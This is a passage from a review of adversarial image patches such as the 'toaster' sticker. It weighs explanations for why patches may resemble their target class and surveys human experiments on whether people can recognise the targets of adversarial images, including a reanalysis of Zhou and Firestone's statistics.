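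Elsayed and colleagues tried this informally on one picture of a cat. They altered it towards "dog" with ensembles of one to ten models, under the same limit on pixel changes, and judged that it looked markedly less like a dog when they used fewer models. They had chosen a cat that already looked rather like a dog, did not use the picture in their experiment on viewers, and offered the comparison only as an intuition. The altered cat also looked less like a dog when they removed a layer that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of a scene. That fits the idea that fine detail hides the target, since blurring stops the attack from relying on fine detail. Both results, however, come from a single picture judged by people who knew what to look for.

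Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged on a much larger scale. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, computed perturbations with 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, but the averages showed shapes, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the averaged perturbation chose the right class from the list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

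These attacks were untargeted, however, and the shape that emerged was a negative of the original object. The shark appeared because the attack was meant to erase a shark. The result therefore shows that averaging can reveal hidden structure, but not that the structure resembles a target. Menn and colleagues did not show people the single-network perturbations, but they tested VGG-16, which classified 5.5% of them and 56.0% of the averages correctly.

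The visible shapes may also help to fool networks. When the researchers applied only the part of the perturbation that lay over the object, the accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. With only the background part, it fell to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background covered slightly more area. The part over the object therefore had more effect, but it could contain invisible patterns as well as the visible shape.

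Menn and colleagues give two examples of targeted attacks. An image of a Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and an image of a hen altered towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. They chose these pairs because the classes are similar. When the classes are unlike, such as a car and a snake, the changes that move an image towards the target differ between networks and tend to cancel when averaged.

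Cancellation is probably less of a problem for the toaster sticker, even though a toaster has little in common with most of the scenes in which the sticker has to work. Brown and colleagues optimised one patch on five networks together instead of averaging five finished patches, and joint optimisation can settle on a single version of the target that works for all the networks.

Robustness to views and transfer between models also seem to go together. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, made two sets of targeted attacks on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. One set came from a standard method. For the other, they deliberately made attacks that would not transfer to similar networks trained from different random starting weights. They then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to both:

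| Attack | Still labelled as the target | Back to the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Made not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Attacks that depend on one network's peculiarities usually fail when the picture changes slightly. Averaging over views may therefore reduce an attack's reliance on some of the same peculiarities as averaging over models does. If so, combining the two would help less than their separate effects suggest.

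The standard attacks survived without any optimisation over views, unlike Athalye's adversarial cat image, which stopped working when enlarged by 0.2%. One likely reason is that Crawford and colleagues had trained their network with the same random changes, so it had learned to give the same answer despite them. The attacks also didn't have to resemble anything. A perturbation can survive small changes of view and transfer between networks because it uses something the networks share, even if people can't see it.

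### Maximising a class score

A patch with unrestricted colours, optimised to produce one label, is close to a feature visualization, which is an image optimised to activate a chosen neuron or class. The method in *Feature Visualization* starts from random noise and changes the image in gradient steps. Without further constraints, the result is mostly noise and fine, nonsensical patterns, which the article relates to adversarial examples.

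Researchers use constraints to get recognisable pictures. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, much like the smoothness penalty for printed patches. Others randomly shift, rotate or resize the image before each optimisation step, which is essentially expectation over transformation. According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations seem to work very well, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail.

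Brown and colleagues needed random transformations to make the sticker work in many scenes. The same transformations help researchers produce recognisable pictures of classes, which is a good reason to expect some toaster features in the sticker. The transformations contain no information about toasters, so any such features probably come from the networks. That is an advantage over visualizations that use a separate model of real images, where it can be hard to tell which details came from the classifier.

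Patches may be less recognisable because their makers often maximise the target class's probability, which can rise when the scores of other classes fall. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the target's score before the softmax produces better-looking pictures. The article gives the suppression of other classes as the standard explanation, but also suggests that optimising through the softmax may be harder. Under either explanation, a patch trained on the toaster score alone should look more like a toaster than one trained on the toaster probability.

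Visualizations also show how little of an object a network may need. In one picture in the article, a neuron seems to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. But when the researchers generated several different pictures for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the pictures mostly shared a fur texture. The neuron also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies.

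If shiny metal with dark slots raises the classifier's toaster score enough, a toaster patch doesn't need a lever, a cord or the outline of a box. One optimisation run usually produces one picture, so the patch might also show only one of several patterns that would work.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a way to separate what networks use from what people see. In their account, a feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and consider a problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

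$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose feature A has an average agreement of 0.7 with the label, and a small attack can lower it by 0.3. Feature B has an average agreement of 0.9, but the same attack can lower it by 2. Under attack, A's average falls to 0.4, which still points to the right class, while B's falls to −1.1, which points to the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it favours B. If B is a faint texture, people may never notice the feature the network relies on most.

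To test whether such features help with classification, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures slightly so that a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the pictures to match. An altered dog might still look like a dog to people but have the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about cats that people could not see.

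This weakens one step in Elsayed and colleagues' argument. They treat human-meaningful features as a sign that an attack carries information about its target, which may be true, but an attack can also carry such information without looking meaningful. This also suggests why attacks transfer, because two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same non-robust features. Adding more models to an ensemble keeps the features that the models share, whether or not people can see them.

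Robustness to changes of view also differs from robustness in this sense, which concerns the worst small change to the pixels. A patch has to survive rotations, shifts and resizing. The standard attacks on CIFAR-10 survived random changes of view 95.1% of the time, and Crawford and colleagues attribute such attacks largely to non-robust features. A patch that survives changes of view may therefore work through non-robust features.

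A patch's colours can change completely, so it can include features that a faint perturbation could never add, such as the shape of a toaster. But the objective doesn't require such features, and a picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the sticker.

Visible and invisible features may not be sharply divided. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Enlarging and repeating such a part could make it visible, which would explain how a patch might show fragments of its target but not the whole object.

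Researchers also dispute how much this theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Crawford and colleagues found that many weak attacks exploit flaws specific to one network, while stronger attacks mostly use features shared with similar networks.

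They also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to keep only robust features in the training pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way on those pictures was 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. They conclude that the pictures still contained non-robust features.

### Gradients that look like objects

Researchers use adversarial training to make a network rely on robust features. At each step they attack the training pictures and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. In a standard network, the gradient with respect to the image mostly resembles noise, but after adversarial training it tends to follow edges and parts that people recognise. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

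Menn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on adversarial training, which roughly favours small gradients because they limit how much an attack can change a picture's score. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in real photographs. A linear classifier with weights of 10 and −8 gives the same scores on those photographs as one with weights of 1 and 1, since both pairs add up to 2. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can move the first classifier's score by 1.8 and the second's by only 0.2. Adversarial training therefore favours the equal weights, which form a smooth patch instead of a sharp contrast that never appears in the photographs.

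*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) draws on a more general version of this idea by Srinivas and colleagues. The data manifold is the small part of the space of all possible pictures that realistic pictures occupy. If a network's output is less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it, the network's gradients must lie roughly along the manifold. In the two-pixel example, realistic pictures are those with equal values, and following the gradient with weights of 1 and 1 keeps the values equal. Following such a gradient towards "toaster" should change a picture in the ways that real photographs differ from one another.

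*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes using an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator towards a chosen class, because the classifier's gradients should add features that people associate with that class. This expectation is based on earlier work, and the passage does not report a test of what viewers see.

A stricter test starts from noise and follows the gradient until the network assigns the image to a chosen class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran this test on 18 networks that classify CIFAR-10 pictures, continuing until the chosen class had a probability above 90%. They used no random transformations and no model of real images. The table shows the results for four of the networks. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly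 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 43.21% | none |
| 60.04% | dog, horse |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer |

Even the most robust of these networks produced recognisable pictures for only three of the ten classes. On ImageNet, robust networks produced some recognisable textures and parts of objects. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and knew the class names, so viewers who didn't know them might recognise fewer.

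Salvatore and colleagues attribute the noise to the huge variety of pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. For a standard network, the pictures assigned to a class vary in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of the class vary in roughly 10 to 20. An optimiser that starts from noise can therefore reach the target class with small changes, and the picture will still look like noise. More robust networks assign a narrower range of pictures to each class, so the optimiser has to make larger changes.

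Requiring a patch to work from many views and on several models also narrows the range of patterns that will work. But the range is also narrower for the network with 43.21% robust accuracy than for the standard network, and it still gives no recognisable pictures. Narrowing the range makes a recognisable picture more likely only if it rules out enough of the meaningless patterns, and neither requirement depends on whether people can recognise the pattern.

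Aligned gradients don't directly explain the toaster sticker either, because Brown and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet classifiers. But they do lead to the prediction that patches computed on adversarially trained networks should look more like their targets than patches computed on ordinary ones, even with the same views and number of models.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are compatible, but they predict different results when a researcher varies one part of the attack:

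| Explanation | Wider range of views | More models | Larger patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views cancel fine detail | coarser patterns | little change | room for more coarse shapes |
| Models cancel each other's peculiarities | little change | a clearer shared pattern, with smaller gains from each added model | little change |
| The patch is a feature visualization | less noise and clearer parts, up to a point | parts that all the models use | more parts, or repeated ones |
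| Robust features make the target visible | little change | little change unless the new models are adversarially trained | more room for robust features, though the attack may not use them |

A wider range of views shouldn't make a patch more recognisable indefinitely. If a patch has to work at every angle, a pair of horizontal slots helps only some of the time, so the optimiser may replace it with a round or repeating pattern. Size also limits what a patch can show. If only stripes with a period of at least 16 pixels survive, a patch 50 pixels wide can fit about three, and one 100 pixels wide about six. Larger patches should therefore show objects more completely, if the network responds to complete objects.

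A researcher would have to keep the pattern's strength constant to separate these effects, because Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views requires larger changes, and a stronger pattern is easier to see whatever it shows. The researcher should also choose the target classes at random, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one easily drawn object, such as a toaster.

Viewers could also see the target class in a patch because they know the label, without any of these mechanisms. Coarse shapes give viewers more to interpret than noise does, so a patch might look more like a toaster as the range of views grows, even if it contains no more information about toasters. To check this, a researcher could show everyone the same patch, telling some viewers that its target class is "toaster" and others that it is "radio". If the likeness comes mainly from the label, the second group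 should find about as many radio features as the first group finds toaster features.

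## Experiments on whether people can see the target class

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people who don't know the toaster sticker's target class say what they see in it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, write that the sticker "looks quite like a toaster", but did not test this. The evidence comes from other adversarial images: photographs with faint changes, small patches, recoloured 3D objects and abstract patterns. In nearly all of these experiments people picked from a set of options, so the results measure forced-choice agreement, not unprompted recognition.

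### Faint changes and a very short look

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on neural networks could also influence people who saw an image only briefly. They showed 38 subjects photographs from three pairs of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. They computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, using ten networks at once, and changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a 255-step scale. Changes of that size are noticeable on a screen, but a cat altered towards "dog" still looks like a cat to someone who has time to study it.

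Subjects saw each photograph for about 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten frames of random black and white noise. They pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The short exposure causes some errors even on unaltered photographs, so a small extra effect can be measured. It also gives the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lack.

People might make more errors on altered photographs just because the pictures are messier, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. A flipped perturbation has the same contrast and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright version. Their accuracy was lower with it in 61 of 91 cases, where a case is one subject's results on one pair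 of classes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the rise in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the flipped control has a weakness. An upright perturbation may cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one falls elsewhere. When they repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the effect in the brief test may therefore come from the perturbation hiding these details.

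The condition in which both answers were wrong avoids this problem, because hiding part of an aeroplane doesn't give people a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". Elsayed and colleagues found that people still chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables, and it was reliable only when people answered quickly.

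So the perturbations contained something about the target class that people could use, at least when they had little time. But this doesn't test patches. Each perturbation was faint, spread over a whole photograph of another object, and computed for that photograph alone. The researchers also added a layer to the networks that imitates the eye's blurring, to make the perturbations more likely to affect people. A patch is plainly visible, people can look at it for as long as they like, and nobody designed the toaster sticker to affect people.

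### The same question without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much fainter changes, from 2 to 16 steps per pixel value. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two copies of one photograph side by side, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. Both questions used the same two pictures, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could not produce the result.

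People chose the copy expected from the networks' perturbations about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing. With the smallest change, 2 steps, they chose it on 52% of trials. A network that wasn't used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

The effect is real but tiny, and it falls far short of making people see a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the question "which looks more like a cat?" has no sensible answer if the photograph shows an omelette. When participants classified single altered images directly, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

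The researchers also compared perturbations computed with two kinds of network: a convolutional one, which applies small local filters, and a self-attention one, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. When people saw the two kinds side by side, they reliably judged the self-attention version to be more like the target. Those perturbations had more structure along edges, and the network that made them relied somewhat more on shape. However, when the researchers tested each kind separately, the scores were almost the same, 52.5% and 51.5%. Brown and colleagues trained the toaster sticker on convolutional networks only, so a sticker trained on self-attention networks might look more like a toaster, but this would need a separate test.

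### Guessing what the machine said

Zhou and Firestone used patterns that people can see clearly. They told online subjects about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each image. They ran eight experiments, most with 200 subjects.

Two of these experiments come closest to testing patches and posters. One used 22 images made with LaVAN, Karmon and colleagues' method for putting a small patch in the corner of a photograph. According to Zhou and Firestone, Karmon and colleagues had noticed that the patches sometimes look like miniature versions of their targets. Subjects chose between the machine's label for an image and a label drawn at random from the other images in the set. For example, one image was a subway train with a patch that made Inception v3 label it "milk can", so "milk can" was one of the two choices. Each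 label came with five ordinary photographs of its class. 87% of subjects chose the machine's label more often than chance, and for all 22 images, subjects chose the machine's label more often than the random one.

The other experiment used 106 of Athalye and colleagues' 3D objects, such as an orange that the classifier labels a power drill. Subjects saw three rendered views of each object and again chose between the target and a random label, each illustrated by five photographs. 83% of subjects chose the target more often than chance, and subjects as a group did so for 78% of images. For the remaining objects, roughly 23 of the 106, people chose a random label at least as often as the target.

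Zhou and Firestone selected successful attacks for both sets. They used only LaVAN images that the classifier assigned to the target class with more than 75% confidence, and only 3D objects that it assigned to the target class with more than 95% confidence from at least three views. They showed subjects the three best views of each object. If more confident attacks also look more like their targets, people would recognise the target class less often in a typical attack.

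The photographs also helped, because someone shown milk cans next to a greyish patch can match the colour or sheen without ever having thought of a milk can. Since the instructions mentioned surprising answers, subjects knew to disregard the train. The task measures whether the pattern shares features with its target and whether people can find them when they know what to look for.

Zhou and Firestone accept most of this. They doubt that their subjects truly recognised most of the images, or could easily have named the target classes without some idea of the options. They add that a classifier must also pick from a fixed list.

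Their explanation distinguishes looking like a thing from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, and a snakeskin shoe has a snake's features without appearing to be a snake. People can make the two judgements separately, but a classifier can only pick a label from its list, so it labels a pattern "bagel" even if the pattern looks only slightly more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. If that is right, the classifier's confidence may be stranger than its choice of label.

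### The "knowable noise" conjecture

From these results Zhou and Firestone drew a general prediction, which they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. They expect an attack to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class if:

- a physical sensor, such as the eye, can register the pattern
- the attack is robust and transfers to other models
- the attacked system recognises a wide range of images about as accurately as people do

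The conjecture is only that such attacks will "tend to" produce a resemblance, so a single patch that doesn't look like its target class wouldn't refute it. It is also unclear about whether people must see the resemblance unprompted or only when choosing between the target class and a random label.

The conditions exclude several apparent counterexamples. The panda perturbation is too faint to see. Eykholt and colleagues' black and white stickers don't look much like a speed-limit sign, but the classifiers they fooled were trained only on road signs. Lee and Kolter's zebra-striped patch had no target class. But the toaster sticker fits the conditions well.

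The LaVAN patches and the 3D objects fit less well. Both attacks used only Inception v3, so nobody had shown that either set transfers to other models. Only the 3D objects were robust to changes of view.

The 3D objects were harder to decipher than the patches, as the average scores in the next part show. If robustness made a target visible, they should have been easier. The comparison isn't fair, because a patch can take any colour, while the texture of a 3D orange had to stay close to that of an ordinary orange. But the experiments don't directly support the idea that more robust attacks look more like their targets.

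### How 88% and 10% can describe the same experiment

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's public data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They reported the mean agreement, which is the average share of images on which a person chose the machine's label. The table shows it beside the original measures. "Evolved patterns" are images that an evolutionary algorithm evolved from scratch until AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, confidently labelled them.

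| Images | Options | Subjects above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
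| Patterns like television static | match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 other digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| LaVAN patches | machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects | machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

The third row looks contradictory. How can 88% of people beat chance when people agreed with the machine only 10% of the time?

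Each subject labelled 48 images, choosing from 48 labels each time. Someone guessing would match the machine on one image on average, so one match is chance level. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. A subject who matched the machine on two images therefore counted as much as one who matched it on all 48.

Even blindfolded subjects would often pass this test. The number of matches $k$ for a blind guesser follows the binomial distribution:

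$$P(k)=\binom{48}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives a probability of 36.4% for no matches, 37.2% for one and 26.4% for two or more. The share counted as above chance is 26.4% plus half of 37.2%, or 45%.

If every subject had a 10.1% chance of matching the machine on each image, they would average about 4.9 matches out of 48. Fewer than 1% would have no matches and about 3% would have one, so the method would count about 98% of them as above chance. The real figure was 88%, because some people were more likely than others to match the machine. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on half the images.

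The share of people who score above chance also depends on the length of the test. In the digit experiment, each subject saw 100 digits, and random guessing would give about 11 matches. A person with a true success rate of 16% would get more than that roughly nine times in ten, which is close to the 89% of subjects that Zhou and Firestone reported as above chance. With 1,000 digits, nearly everyone with the same slight advantage would score above chance.

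The share of subjects who show an effect measures how widespread it is, and mean agreement measures how large it is. Both measures are correct, but size matters more for judging whether a patch looks like its target.

Mean agreement also depends on the number of options. A simple correction is to suppose that a person knows the answer for some share $s$ of the images and guesses blindly on the rest. If $a$ is the agreement and $g$ the rate from guessing, then

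$$s=\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

For the LaVAN patches $s$ is 47%, and for the 3D objects it is 19%. But $s$ is not a rate of recognition, because for the same evolved patterns it is 48% with two options and 8% with 48 options. If people had recognised the object in half of the images, they would also have found its name on the longer list. Most of the success with two options must therefore come from ruling out a poor alternative. The 8% is probably somewhat too low, since people may have skimmed the longer list.

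Nobody has shown people the LaVAN patches with 48 labels, so it's unclear how far their 47% would fall. For that figure, Dujmović and colleagues list 10 LaVAN images in their table and don't explain why Zhou and Firestone report 22.

### Alternatives that share the same features

Dujmović and colleagues also tested people with alternative labels that suited the pattern. They took ten of the evolved patterns and gave each one four possible labels, including the machine's. For a glowing orange curve that the machine labelled "volcano", 100 subjects saw the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also go with an orange glow. Another 100 subjects saw alternatives drawn at random from the original 48 labels.

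People chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, and 28.5% of the time when they were competing labels. Guessing would give 25%, so the second difference is very small, though statistically reliable. AlexNet had given each pattern its label with more than 99% confidence, even though its 1,000 classes included all the competing labels.

For these patterns, then, people could narrow the answer down to a group of things that share a colour or shape, but could hardly pick out the target within it. Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule this out by offering the machine's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" against "bagel", and people still preferred the first choice 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with 99% confidence in its first choice scores the other labels almost equally, so its second choice needn't be the label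 a person would find hardest to reject.

The test used evolved patterns rather than patches or 3D objects, so its result may not apply to them. A LaVAN patch, for example, might contain a small recognisable object where an evolved pattern contains only a coloured curve. But the two experiments on LaVAN patches and 3D objects used random alternative labels, which also made the evolved patterns look easy to decipher. Their scores are therefore best read as upper estimates until someone repeats the experiments with competing labels.

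Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen the competing labels by looking for ones that fitted, so other people naturally found that they fitted too. This is a fair description of the test, and it means the 28.5% shows only that people don't single out the machine's label, not that they reject it. A stronger design would choose the alternatives by a rule, for example by taking the labels whose real photographs are closest to the pattern in colour and texture.

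### One class, several patterns

Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether the choice of image matters. They had five evolved patterns for each of ten classes, and 100 people picked the pattern most like each class and the one least like it. New subjects then saw one set or the other and chose between the network's label and random alternatives. They agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns most like their class, but below chance on those least like it, meaning that they preferred the other labels. The network was equally confident about both sets.

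Another optimisation run could produce a toaster sticker that works as well but looks less like a toaster. If researchers print the sticker they find most striking, readers will overestimate how often patches look like their targets. Brown and colleagues don't report choosing theirs this way, but the widely reproduced version is only one example. Given the spread among the evolved patterns, it is weak evidence of how other patches look.

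Firestone interpreted the experiment differently. He and Zhou had used the patterns that the original researchers displayed in their paper, without selecting them for resemblance. They had also predicted that an attack would produce some images people can decipher and some they can't, and he saw the experiment as confirming this. The two sides hardly disagree on this point. Such a mixture gives some support to the conjecture, but it doesn't support the idea that every successful pattern looks like its target.

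### Patterns that nobody could decipher

How often people agree with the machine also depends on the type of image. In a test with ten labels, where guessing gives 10% agreement, people agreed with the machine on about 26% of the patterns evolved to fool ImageNet networks. Agreement was close to chance for patterns evolved to fool a network that reads handwritten digits, and at chance for those digit patterns that looked like static.

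Dujmović and colleagues then made new static-like images for networks trained on ImageNet. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen class more than 99% confidence. Subjects saw three such images alongside five photographs of the target class and had to pick the image that contained the target. They did no better than chance overall, and their accuracy was not reliably above chance for any single image.

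The optimisation didn't include random shifts and rotations, so this finding agrees with the feature visualization work and doesn't count against the conjecture, which covers only robust attacks. But it does show that a network's confidence in a label is no evidence that people can see the target.

Zhou and Firestone argue that people can't see the target class in very fine patterns because the eye lacks the resolution, in which case we learn little from the failure about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues accept that this might apply to some images but not to all. Networks also make errors when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual pose, changes that people can see clearly. Limited resolution may explain the results for static, but it can't explain why people preferred other labels for some of the coarse evolved patterns.

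### Patterns that fool ten networks

The last of these experiments comes closest to the conjecture's second condition. From 10,000 evolved patterns, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 92.6%. If patterns that transfer between networks contain features that people also use, people should agree with the networks' labels more often for these patterns.

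When the alternatives were random labels, people again chose the networks' label more often than chance, about as often as they had for the earlier patterns. They chose it less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. They also agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they weren't simply answering at random.

Two choices in the design made low agreement more likely. First, before the experiment, one of the researchers removed patterns that he judged to be real pictures of their class. Zhou and Firestone's original set included one such pattern, a "chainlink fence" that plainly looked like a chain-link fence. These patterns are the most favourable cases for the idea that transferable patterns come to look like their targets, though someone studying ordinary attacks might want to leave them out because a good picture of a fence isn't a trick. The paper doesn't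 say how many were removed.

The other choice was to base the competing labels on what people said they saw. Twenty people first looked at the patterns and suggested three names for each. The researchers used these names to select the competing labels, leaving out any that overlapped in meaning with the target. Given these alternatives, it isn't surprising that subjects chose the networks' label less often.

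That first step, in which people supplied their own names, comes closest in this literature to testing unprompted recognition. But the paper uses the names only to build the experiment and doesn't report how often anyone named the target. That count would have been more informative about resemblance than the forced choice that followed.

The 20 patterns were also optimised only to work as fixed digital images, not to survive the changes of angle and size that a patch has to survive. The result weakens the idea that transfer between networks is enough to make a target visible, but it does not test the effect of averaging over views.

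### What the two sides disagree about

The critique began as a conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019). The longer 2020 paper framed this claim as a question in its title. Firestone reviewed the longer paper for the journal eLife and signed his review, which the journal published with the replies from Dujmović and colleagues.

Firestone mainly objected that the critique was aimed at a claim he had never made. The researchers who evolved the patterns in 2015 had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and he and Zhou had set out to show that this was wrong. He compared the 2015 claim to saying that a diet is completely ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most lose only a pound. Likewise, if nearly everyone agrees with the machine more often than chance, the patterns can't be totally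 unrecognizable, however small the agreement. He added that mean agreement was above chance in every one of his experiments, so the reanalysis confirmed his conclusion.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2015 paper had said only that it was possible to produce unrecognisable patterns, not that all the patterns were unrecognisable. They also pointed to stronger language in Zhou and Firestone's paper, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and the suggestion that adversarial images share "core visual features" with the things networks mistake them for. They thought the agreement came from surface features such as colour, helped by the choice of alternatives, and gave no reason to think that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. But they withdrew some of their own wording, including a description of the original statistics as unsound.

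Both sides accept that people agree with the networks more often than chance but far from always. They disagree about what kind of feature produces the agreement. The critics have the better evidence on the evolved patterns, because agreement almost disappeared when the alternatives shared the same surface features. The question is still open for patches and 3D objects. This dispute is part of a larger one about whether deep networks are good models of human vision. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues say in a later paper, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, that nearly everyone involved expects such networks to play an important part in modelling vision, and that the disputes are about what models are for.

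### Brain activity and robust networks

Brain activity is another possible measure, besides choices between labels. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) recorded it with functional magnetic resonance imaging in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*. Their subjects saw 40 ordinary photographs, 40 slightly altered ones that AlexNet mislabelled, and 40 noise-like images that AlexNet put in the same classes as the photographs with more than 99% confidence. Each image stayed on the screen for two seconds.

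In the brain's early visual areas, responses to the altered photographs resembled responses to the ordinary ones, but responses to the noise did not, which largely matches what people see. A model that predicted brain responses to ordinary photographs also predicted responses to the altered ones, but not to the noise. The study had only three subjects, one of them an author. The optimiser also worked on a single fixed view and a single network, so the noise images are closer to the static that nobody could decipher than to a patch.

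*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier designed to resist them by combining information from several resolutions of a picture. The attacks changed pixel values by at most 8 steps, a limit at which researchers normally assume that people will see no change of class. When a lecture audience in Lausanne saw the altered images with a short list of classes, they agreed with the attack's target label. The paper takes this as a sign that the model is closely aligned with human perception. But the demonstration was informal, with no figures for how many people agreed and no control images, and the short list raises the same problem as Zhou and Firestone's random alternatives.

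A more systematic comparison gives a less favourable result. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used images optimised to make pairs of models disagree, which exposes differences that ordinary photographs would hide. On these images, 17 robust classifiers not used to make them agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Four other robust classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but not as well as the majority answer of other people did. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) similarly summarises earlier comparisons as finding systematic differences between people and models, whether people had limited or unlimited time.

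No classifier can be expected to match people better than they match each other, so the 81.3% agreement between people is a useful benchmark. The robust classifiers come fairly close to it, but the remaining gap of 14 points is too wide to treat them as a substitute for human viewers. A researcher could not use a robust network to settle whether a patch looks like a toaster, even if the network's gradients look like objects. The prediction that patches computed on such networks should look more like their targets also has not been tested on people.

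## Patches that work while showing something else

A patch does not have to look like a toaster to make classifiers output "toaster". In the paper that introduced the toaster sticker, Brown and colleagues computed a peace-sign-shaped patch that resembles tie-dyed cloth, and found that it could still produce that output.

### What a disguise costs

To disguise a patch, the attacker chooses an ordinary picture, $p_{orig}$, and adds a limit to the training objective:

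$$\lVert p-p_{orig}\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

Every pixel value in the patch $p$ must then stay within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding value in the chosen picture. If a value in the tie-dye picture is 0.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the optimiser can use only values between 0.5 and 0.7 there. A small $\epsilon$ keeps the tie-dye easy to recognise but limits how much the optimiser can change the picture to fool the classifier.

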